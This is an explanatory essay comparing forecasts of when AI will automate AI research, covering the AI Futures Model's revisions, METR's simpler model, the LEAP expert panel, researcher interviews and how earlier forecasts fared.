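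Even if METR is right about the cause, its finding is stronger evidence about when AI will automate research than about what will happen afterwards. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that full automation is closer if AI is already speeding up research more than expected and is itself improving faster. But an intelligence explosion also requires the feedback loop to be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

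Davidson breaks this loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so if the first link doubles in strength while a shortage of chips halves the strength of the second, the loop is no stronger than before.

Davidson's view of the first link changed the most. Anthropic's models improved by about two years' worth of progress at the old pace, and useful AI labour seems to have grown much more than Davidson would have expected from that improvement.

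The link from labour to research effort looks only slightly stronger. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra labour barely helps. For example, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute would limit the software speed-up to a doubling, less than the 2.5-fold increase in Cotra's derivation. At an elasticity of 0.83, a labour uplift of about 8 would be enough for that increase, and the ceiling would be about 30 times the old pace. Anthropic's results so far don't show whether the ceiling is that high, or whether algorithms would keep improving if training runs stopped getting larger.

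Davidson revises the link from effort to capability slightly upward, because some of the speed-up in late 2025 seems to have come from progress being easier than expected. Readers who doubt that AI supplied much extra labour would need to make a larger revision to explain the speed-up. But Davidson notes that if hiring or experiment compute also sped up significantly, they could account for the faster progress, and none of the three links would need to be stronger than Davidson had thought.

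## How do forecasting models turn this evidence into a date?

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and gave a median date of 2050 for AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model (2023) used a similar computing requirement but let AI speed up its own development. It gave a date of 2040, which moved to roughly 2030 after an update for faster growth in compute and algorithms.

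The AI Futures Project thinks forecasters can now extrapolate from what AI systems already do instead of from comparisons with the human brain. Its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, extends a benchmark trend until AI can do all of a company's coding, then simulates how research proceeds from there. In each of many runs, the computer draws a value for each of the model's 33 parameters from a range the forecaster has chosen, and records when the milestones arrive. The forecast is the median date across the runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland choose different ranges, so the model gives them different dates.

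### From effective compute to an Automated Coder

Each run simulates a loop in which effective compute determines how much coding AI can do, faster coding speeds up research, and research raises effective compute. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The curve levels off at 105% rather than 100%, so that AI can do every coding task at some finite level of effective compute. Coding tasks are strong complements in the model, so the last few tasks that AI can't do limit how much automating the others speeds up coding.

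The hard part is estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) needs. For the December version, the group related METR's time horizon to effective compute, extended the trend and guessed what horizon an AC would have. Kokotajlo's median guess was three years of human work at an 80% success rate. No test is nearly that long, and Kokotajlo wondered in the same post whether a month might be enough or a hundred years might be necessary.

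The shape of the trend matters even more than the threshold. Both forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to be a little easier than the last, because they think AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, at which point its horizon would be infinite. Suppose the horizon has to grow from two hours to about one working year, which is ten doublings. Suppose also that the first doubling takes four months. (The model uses effective compute instead of months, but months are simpler.) If every doubling takes four months, all ten take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, they take 64. When Kokotajlo changed only this setting, to a constant doubling rate, his date for the AC became five years later, 2034.

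This assumption was already controversial. In 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the earlier timeline model behind *AI 2027*. One of the main objections was that accelerating doublings largely determined the result. The arithmetic supports this objection. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon in the example becomes infinite after 40 months, wherever it starts. A starting horizon a million times shorter would add twenty doublings but only about a year. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the curve the forecasters chose and very little on the starting horizon, which is the model's main piece of evidence. The forecasters replied that they still thought their forecast was the best available, and they challenged critics to produce a better one.

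### How a new model added five years

The AI Futures Project rebuilt the model and found mistakes of its own in the process. With every parameter at its median, the old model put the superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the AC, in January 2027, while the new one put it in December 2031. The group's breakdown of the difference is approximate.

| Change in the model | Delay |
|---|---|
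| AI helps research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counted as a separate input | 1 year |

The two-year delay came partly from correcting an oversight. The old model ignored that ideas get harder to find, so AI that doubled the output of software research would have doubled the pace of progress indefinitely. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help on the way to full automation. Only about seven months of the five years came from AI systems falling short of the expected 80% horizon, so the forecast moved mainly because the forecasters changed their minds about how research works.

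That should worry anyone who relies on the date, but modelling is still useful. The mistakes could be found because the group had written down its assumptions. Lifland had also distrusted the old model enough to forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, when the model's median was late 2028, and the new version suggested he was right to.

### Research taste and what follows automation

In the model, once AI can do all the coding, chips for experiments are the scarce resource, so further progress depends mostly on research taste. The forecast then depends on two estimates. The first is how many times more a company's best researchers get out of each experiment than its median researcher does. Lifland's median estimate was 3.7 until August 2026, when he raised it to 4. The second is how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. The group based this on how fast AI had passed through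 the human range on other skills, which is a reasonable starting point but assumes that taste will improve as those skills did.

The last stage begins when AI's research taste matches that of the best human researchers and people no longer contribute. The main question is whether better taste, without more chips or further gains in coding, can make each doubling of AI's research uplift come faster than the one before. This is close to asking whether r is above 1, but for taste alone. With Lifland's median parameters, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, but the doublings get faster in 38% of runs.

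If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 20% longer, a 32-fold gain takes about 22 months. In the old *AI 2027* model, each doubling took roughly 70% as long as the last, so the same gain would take a little over eight months from the same three-month start. About 17% of the new model's runs are at least that fast. The share rises to 35% among runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, consistent with the model's general pattern of earlier dates going with faster takeoffs.

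Compute keeps growing throughout each simulation, which stops most of the slower ones from stalling completely. In August the group also began simulating the leading company's training runs, because a better algorithm doesn't help until someone has trained a model with it. This change made the fastest takeoffs less likely. Lifland adjusts the model's forecast towards faster takeoffs, because the model leaves out AI that designs chips, builds them or automates the wider economy. In December the model gave a 43% chance of going from the AC to superintelligence in under three years, and he raised it to 60%.

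### Which numbers are measured?

The group is open about the fact that only some of its parameters come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of METR's horizon | 5.5 months in December, 4 to 4.5 in April | Measured, though it depends on the period chosen |
| Speed at which research taste improves | Varies by forecaster | Inferred from AI's progress on other skills |
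| Horizon an AC needs | 3 years, later 1 year (Kokotajlo) | Judgement |
| Whether doublings get easier | Somewhat easier | Judgement |
| How well labour replaces compute | Elasticity of about 0.87 | Judgement, with a range that includes 1 |
| Best researcher's gain per experiment, compared with the median researcher's | 3.7 times, later 4 (Lifland) | Judgement, later informed by an evaluation of taste |

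The measurements mostly describe the past, so forecasters rely on judgement to estimate how far today's AI is from an automated research company. Better data on horizons would therefore have fixed only part of the problem, and the measurements have also become harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) estimates that AI's 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's test suite. Its author had expected it to be about 4 times as long.

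A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half at the recent rate. The same essay puts horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a half or a third of METR's. That is a much smaller gap than the factor of 33 Naam calculated for OpenAI, although Naam compared 80% horizons. Coding at an AI company includes both easy-to-check and hard-to-check work, so the claim that an AC needs a one-year horizon is ambiguous unless it specifies the kind of task.

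### METR's model with eight parameters

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a February note by Thomas Kwa, begins with the same complaint. Kwa found that the parameter for whether horizon doublings get easier or harder could move the AC from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the value, so the simpler model leaves it out altogether. It has eight parameters and two equations:

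growth rate of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is compute and L is the number of human researchers. The share of research tasks that AI can do is f, and people work only on the remaining 1 − f. If AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many people, which is an uplift of 10. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the standard equation for the feedback loop.

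The second equation converts capability into automation. In it, C × S is effective compute, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly that share rises from there. With Kwa's range for v, going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Near the middle of that range, going from 50% to 99% takes about half a million times as much.

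This is enough to estimate the date roughly. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, or thirteenfold combined. At that rate, a half-million-fold increase takes just over five years. But Kwa also assumes that only 25% to 50% of the work was automated in January 2026, that compute growth slows after 2029, and that ideas get harder to find. The full model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

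In this model, putting more researchers on each task helps surprisingly little. Going from no automation to 99% gives each remaining task a hundred times as many people, but if α is 0.2, well within Kwa's range, research speeds up only about 2.5-fold. Much of the progress comes from growth in compute. The date is most sensitive to two exponents, v, which sets how quickly automation rises with capability, and β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is much less sensitive to how much weight Kwa gives labour relative to compute.

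Most of Kwa's simplifications should make the forecast later. Kwa assumes that AI never reaches 100% automation, that superhuman research taste doesn't exist, and that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage on the others. Even so, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035 in most runs. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

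That conclusion is a little strong for a model that took about 15 hours of work and whose parameters are, in Kwa's words, "basically educated guesses". Nobody can test the model against the past either, because AI automated so little research before 2025. It is simpler than the AI Futures Model but related to it, so the two are not independent. Its main advantage is that readers can see what determines its answer.

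The dispute over uplift matters because different estimates lead to very different dates in this model. An uplift of 2.5 today would mean that AI has automated 60% of the work. With v at the same middle value and effective compute growing thirteenfold a year, 99% automation would then be more than four and a half years away. An uplift of 10 would mean that AI has automated 90% of the work, and the wait would fall to about two years and eight months. Anthropic's staff have reported uplifts above 10, while METR's February model started from an uplift of between 1.3 and 2.

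### Five forecasts in twenty months

The AI Futures Project has published enough revisions for readers to see how its dates change with new evidence. The rows below give dates for different milestones. The superhuman coder and the AC are coding milestones, while the SAR and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) come later.

| Published | Main change | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* and its timeline model | Superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028 (model medians) |
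| December 2025 | New model, 3 to 5 years later | AC in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Faster horizon trend and newer AI models | AC in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Uplift and revenue added to time horizon | Slightly earlier; even odds of SAR before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | SAR likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

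Kokotajlo and colleagues changed their forecast in April partly because METR had released a new version of its test and recent models were still on the faster trend. Kokotajlo also made a judgement, lowering the horizon an AC would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, that alone brings the date forward by about six months. The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automation sooner than the group did.

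By August the group wanted to rely less on the horizon, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* introduced two other ways of deciding when AI becomes an Automated Coder (AC). The preferred one extrapolates coding uplift minus 1, so that no help from AI counts as zero. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, an uplift of 20 for an AC, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. That quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028.

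An important advantage of uplift as an anchor is that the date depends less on the threshold. If an AC required an uplift of 32 instead of 20, the date would be only three or four months later. Kokotajlo had already written in December that he would rather extrapolate uplift if anyone had the data.

The data are still the weak point. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. On those figures, the amount above 1 doubled three and a half times, or once every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to five months, partly because Mythos was an unusually large jump and partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He argues that staff exaggeration wouldn't matter much unless it grew over time.

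But subtracting 1 makes the trend very sensitive to exaggeration when uplift is small. If staff overstated both figures by a factor of 1.2, uplift actually rose from 1.04 to 3.3, and uplift minus 1 doubled almost six times instead of three and a half. If they overstated both by 1.5, AI was slowing them down at the start and the growth rate is meaningless. A survey can't really establish a doubling time when its early answers are this close to 1.

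The second new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster then guesses how much revenue a company with an AC would have. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizon all gave him nearly the same date. Since he chose the parameters for all three, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group says it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters.

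### The November revision

Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic made these forecasts out of date. METR's central estimates were a 1.9-fold speed-up, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase. From these, Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone.

Both inputs are uncertain. If the 1.9 were instead 1.3 or 3, the ends of METR's wider range, the part due to AI would be about 1.2 or 2.6. If AI accounted for half of the increase instead of 80%, the central figure would fall from 1.7 to 1.45. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the group recognises that a published curve supports the 1.9, while the 80% depends much more on evidence that outsiders can't see.

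The same article explains how the group concluded that the acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The group used its model to approximate the scenario's trajectory, and in that approximation AI progress was 1.7 times as fast in about April 2027. A simpler conversion puts reality roughly on schedule. *AI 2027* attributed half of AI progress to algorithms, so a total multiplier of 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4 on algorithmic progress. The scenario's algorithmic multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so it would pass 2.4 in about autumn 2026. Including a delay before better algorithms reach a finished AI system, as the group's model does, is probably right, but the five-month lead depends on such details.

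In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that progress would accelerate by a factor of 1.7 or more by November, largely because uplift has a weak effect on overall progress. In the AI Futures Model, researchers have to work about eight times as fast for progress to double. If the relationship is a simple power law, an acceleration of 1.7 requires an uplift of about 5 across all of a researcher's work. Kokotajlo's median in August was an uplift of 2, and only for coding. Lifland and colleagues examined both the model's parameters and its structure but reached no firm conclusions about what had gone wrong.

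They therefore tried several simpler methods alongside the model.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift reported by Anthropic's staff | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each point on the capabilities index adds | July or December 2027 |
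| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson that assumes a software-driven explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but the methods are not independent. Most use Anthropic's data, METR's analysis of those data, or both. Davidson's toy model assumes an intelligence explosion, so it can't be evidence that one is coming. The latest date comes from the staff's estimates of uplift, even though those estimates are probably too high. Lifland and colleagues think a constant growth rate is too cautious for this measure because it leaves out the effect of further automation.

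The group got the February date by filtering runs of its existing model. It discarded every run in which AI's contribution in November 2026 didn't match METR's estimate, then looked at when the remaining runs reached the SAR. This is a standard way to update a model, and it keeps the parameters consistent with one another. But the observation was very unlikely beforehand, so the few runs that remain have unusual settings. Of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7, and those may have done so for the wrong reasons.

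There is some sign of this. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with models' poor research judgement in Epoch AI's tests that autumn. But the August update mentions early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers. AI may have good taste on some research problems and poor taste on others, which a single number for taste can't represent.

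The group also required the surviving runs to show an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026. This made the dates later because runs that start more slowly usually rise too steeply to match, and the remaining runs imply less growth than runs filtered on November alone.

### Is one report enough?

A report can justify a large change to a forecast if its finding would have been very unlikely had the forecast been right. Suppose the 4% was the chance, before METR's assessment, that AI was speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold. Suppose also that METR had an 80% chance of reporting such a figure if it was true, and a 10% chance of reporting it by mistake if the real figure was lower. The report then raises the 4% to 25%. If the chance of a mistaken report was only 2%, the report raises it to about 63%. So much of the evidence is redacted that outsiders can't tell which assumption is closer to the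 truth.

However, this calculation relies too heavily on the old model. Nobody in the group trusted it completely, and an observation that had less than a 4% chance under the model is a reason to trust it less. That supports moving away from the August dates, but also putting little weight on the February 2027 date, because it comes from the same model. The simple extrapolation of research taste depends on fewer assumptions, though it still requires a guess about how much taste AI has now.

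The group also had evidence other than METR's assessment, and some people think the old dates were already inconsistent with what AI companies had been saying. Mowshowitz questions whether forecasters needed METR's staff to tell them this, and thinks many should have revised their forecasts months earlier. Yet he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that others are overreacting. He would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

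Tadepalli objects more specifically that the assessment concerns research on AI and doesn't cover how easily an AI researcher becomes an expert in everything else. Sceptics about superintelligence often accept that AI research will be automated, but doubt that the resulting system could quickly get the data needed to master other fields. The AI Futures Model handles this step very roughly. A forecaster who expects a SAR in the second half of 2027 and gives even odds to TED-AI before 2028 thinks this step will take a few months at most. METR's measurements can't support that part of the forecast. Davidson is also less confident than the AI Futures Project about what follows automation.

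Tadepalli also finds the revisions suspiciously one-sided. In October, Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration, and eight days after the November forecast OpenAI published researchers' answers that imply an uplift of only about 1.3. Neither has prompted a comparable wave of revisions to later dates. This is partly defensible, because only one company has to automate research for the forecast to come true, and a slower rival doesn't make Anthropic slower. But the uplift extrapolation depends on self-reported uplift, and OpenAI's answers are evidence about whether such reports are believable.

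Moving the SAR forecast from around 2029 towards 2027 or 2028 seems reasonable, but treating 2027 as the expected year seems premature. The group's record is a reason for caution. In December 2025, Lifland gave the AC a 10% chance of arriving before mid-2027. Eleven months later, he thought the more advanced SAR would probably arrive by the end of 2027. A revision that large can be justified, but a forecaster who has just made one should expect that the next could also be large, in either direction.

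### Dates that assume nobody slows down

The August and November forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. The group adopted this condition in August, after realising that some members had already been assuming it while others had hardly considered it. This change in the question may account for part of the difference between the earlier and later rows of the revision table, though the group's explanations suggest that part is small.

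The condition matters more in November than it did before, because Lifland and colleagues follow their forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement, which would make the condition false. If that happened and no SAR appeared in 2027, the missed date would not be evidence against the model. The August version can roughly estimate how much later the date would be, since it simulates the leading company's training runs and lets the user reduce the compute available for them. It can't estimate how likely such a limit is.

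## What do surveys and forecasting panels predict?

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few people who share a model. Surveys collect the views of many more people, most of whom have no explicit model of how AI research might speed itself up. The dates from surveys are usually much later. The surveys are also older. The latest of the main panels finished answering on June 10, 2026, about five months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and the two studies most relevant to takeoff are from the summer of 2025.

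### A threefold acceleration before 2029

METR (2025) came closest to asking about takeoff speed, in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The pilot had only 18 participants. Eight were "experts" with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in general forecasting tournaments.

METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

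The threshold is stricter than it looks because the two years must end before 2029, and so must begin by the start of 2027. If progress ran at twice the 2018–2024 pace throughout 2027, it would have to run at four times that pace in 2028 to qualify. An explosion that began in late 2028 would probably come too late to count. Progress from extra chips counts as much as progress from better software, but both groups thought faster growth in physical compute was unlikely and expected any jump to come mainly from post-training.

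METR then asked participants to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration before 2029 rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. Both groups would still think the acceleration unlikely. The experts did think it more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, so they seem to see a large gap between completing research projects and doing a researcher's whole job. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical even then.

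The expert median comes from only eight answers, so one person's change of mind can shift it. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. METR also warns that answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split. The experts' median probabilities for extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, were above 18%, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained when participants assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration.

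### The expert panel's date for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work in the industry.

The panel's most relevant forecasts come from its eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would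 agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They also estimated when this would happen, assuming it did.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption. When the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century is included, the experts' overall chance is 20% by 2039 and reaches 50% only around 2057.

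For Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a roughly similar milestone, Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance before 2028. Some of this gap comes from the definitions. LEAP's definition requires AGI to be on sale at a reasonable price and recognised by a majority of the panel, so a company that automated all of its research but kept the system to itself would not meet it. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, while LEAP's panellists were free to expect a slowdown. Even so, definitions alone seem unlikely to account for a gap of decades.

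The LEAP panel has had little time to react to the evidence from 2026. LEAP asked its panelists in the summer of 2025 (wave 1), and again nine months later (wave 8), where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of technologies, where electricity is level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. By contrast, Mowshowitz reports that many individual forecasters began reconsidering their timelines within weeks of METR's assessment.

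Community forecasts are earlier than the panel's. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reported in February that participants on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register predictions, expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and "general AI" in July 2033. Neither question is about automated research or the speed of takeoff. The same publication cites an earlier panel of 43 superforecasters who gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. LEAP's superforecasters imply a 40% chance by 2047 (half of their 80%), which is 23 years earlier on a loosely comparable question.

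### How much the wording matters

The best-known example is the 69-year gap between the median dates for "tasks" and "occupations" in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI academics, which is now useful mainly as history. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and the date for occupations was 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues add that rephrasing a question can shift its median by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Respondents whose answers shift that easily probably don't have a settled date in mind.

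LEAP asked panellists to estimate what share of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched each of several scenarios. The experts' average for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported as the probability of rapid progress. Readers objected, including titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* timeline model, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute then corrected the wording. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the corrected version, in which the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow".

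The two readings can differ widely. Suppose every expert is certain that progress will look ambiguous in 2030 and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The survey result is 23%, though none of them sees any chance that most of the panel will call it rapid. The result is also 23% if every expert sees a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will.

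A question's exact wording also determines which events count. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert in the ninth wave gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown may not hold if governments impose such restrictions, but restricting a model's release wouldn't necessarily slow research inside the company.

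### What AI researchers say about their own work

Interviews give fewer numbers than surveys but more of the reasoning behind people's forecasts. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from nonprofits and other parts of industry.

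The interviewers asked whether participants expected AI to automate AI research, how that would happen and what would change their minds. They did not calculate a median date. Seventeen participants described a similar sequence: AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs the whole research cycle. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder to automate. Participants raised compute as a possible limit in eleven interviews and data in five.

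Only two of the 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Twenty participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. These answers are compatible because a person can doubt that an explosion will happen and still worry about how dangerous it would be.

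Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One former company researcher said the optimism came from watching earlier objections fail one after another. Others pointed out that people who already believe in this path are more likely to join these companies, which also have an incentive to impress investors. Academics have incentives too, and one said that talk of an intelligence explosion risked making a colleague look like "a bit of a crackpot". The interviews can't show which group is better informed.

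Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. This matters for any forecast that depends on a public product. The abstract reports a higher share, with 17 of 25 expecting such systems to be increasingly for internal use. In a sample this small, slight changes in the question or in how someone classifies a conversation can make a large difference. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort participants' positions into categories, and a single author developed the themes.

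The definition was also broad, covering any AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which today's systems already do. Not all participants were therefore discussing the point at which a company no longer needs human researchers.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of full automation, but some shorter-range forecasts have results.

The largest set comes from a survey in which AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people for predictions for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares these predictions with what happened. The table also includes two forecasts by LEAP's experts for the end of 2026.

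| Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 is a human expert's reference score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
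| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems (LEAP) | 14% by end of 2026 | 33% soon after the survey |
| METR's 80% time horizon (LEAP) | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

AI Digest's forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern. Half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and this half was about as accurate as those who expected it later. Accuracy on benchmarks a year ahead therefore doesn't show whose long-range date to trust. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores are little guide to when AI could do the work.

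LEAP's experts greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 they expected AI to solve 33% of the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The set has only 15 problems, so 33% means solving five of them, which makes the error less dramatic than it sounds. But the institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

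The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon also quickly became outdated. In spring 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the horizon at 80% success would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Epoch AI's index implies a horizon of 26.7 hours for September. Even if that estimate were three times too high, frontier models would still have passed eight hours more than three years before the experts' date.

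Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

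This record is a good reason to move the panels' dates earlier, but it doesn't establish how much earlier. Most of the errors concern tasks with clear scores, which are much easier for agents than open-ended research. The revenue error is harder to discount on those grounds because customers were paying for the work.

### Who answers, and what they have read

AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, so its forecasters already followed AI closely. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that highly capable AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, 25 of whom took part, and found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. People who don't take the subject seriously are less likely to write such papers or spend an hour discussing it.

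Forecasters also read one another's forecasts. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, a market on a site where people bet play money, copies a LEAP question and displays LEAP's forecasts beneath it. A trader who sees the experts' numbers before betting is hardly making an independent forecast. Only about a thousand units of play money are at stake, so one confident trader could also move the price. Forecasters share sources too. Several of Field and colleagues' participants brought up METR's time horizon without prompting, and the AI Futures Model uses the same trend, so when that trend steepens, several apparently separate forecasts move together.

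Group forecasts work well on many other subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms, which resolved over periods of hours to years. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. But there are no past intelligence explosions to show how often forecasts of one come true.

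AI may soon supply many of these forecasts itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. METR's question about what would follow from AI that outperforms people at month-long research is conditional. METR's simpler question, about a threefold acceleration, should have an answer at the start of 2029, but someone will have to judge it because no single benchmark can compare models that far apart. METR's definition therefore relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to decide how much better the later model is.

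## Why do informed forecasters still disagree?

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at 10–20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

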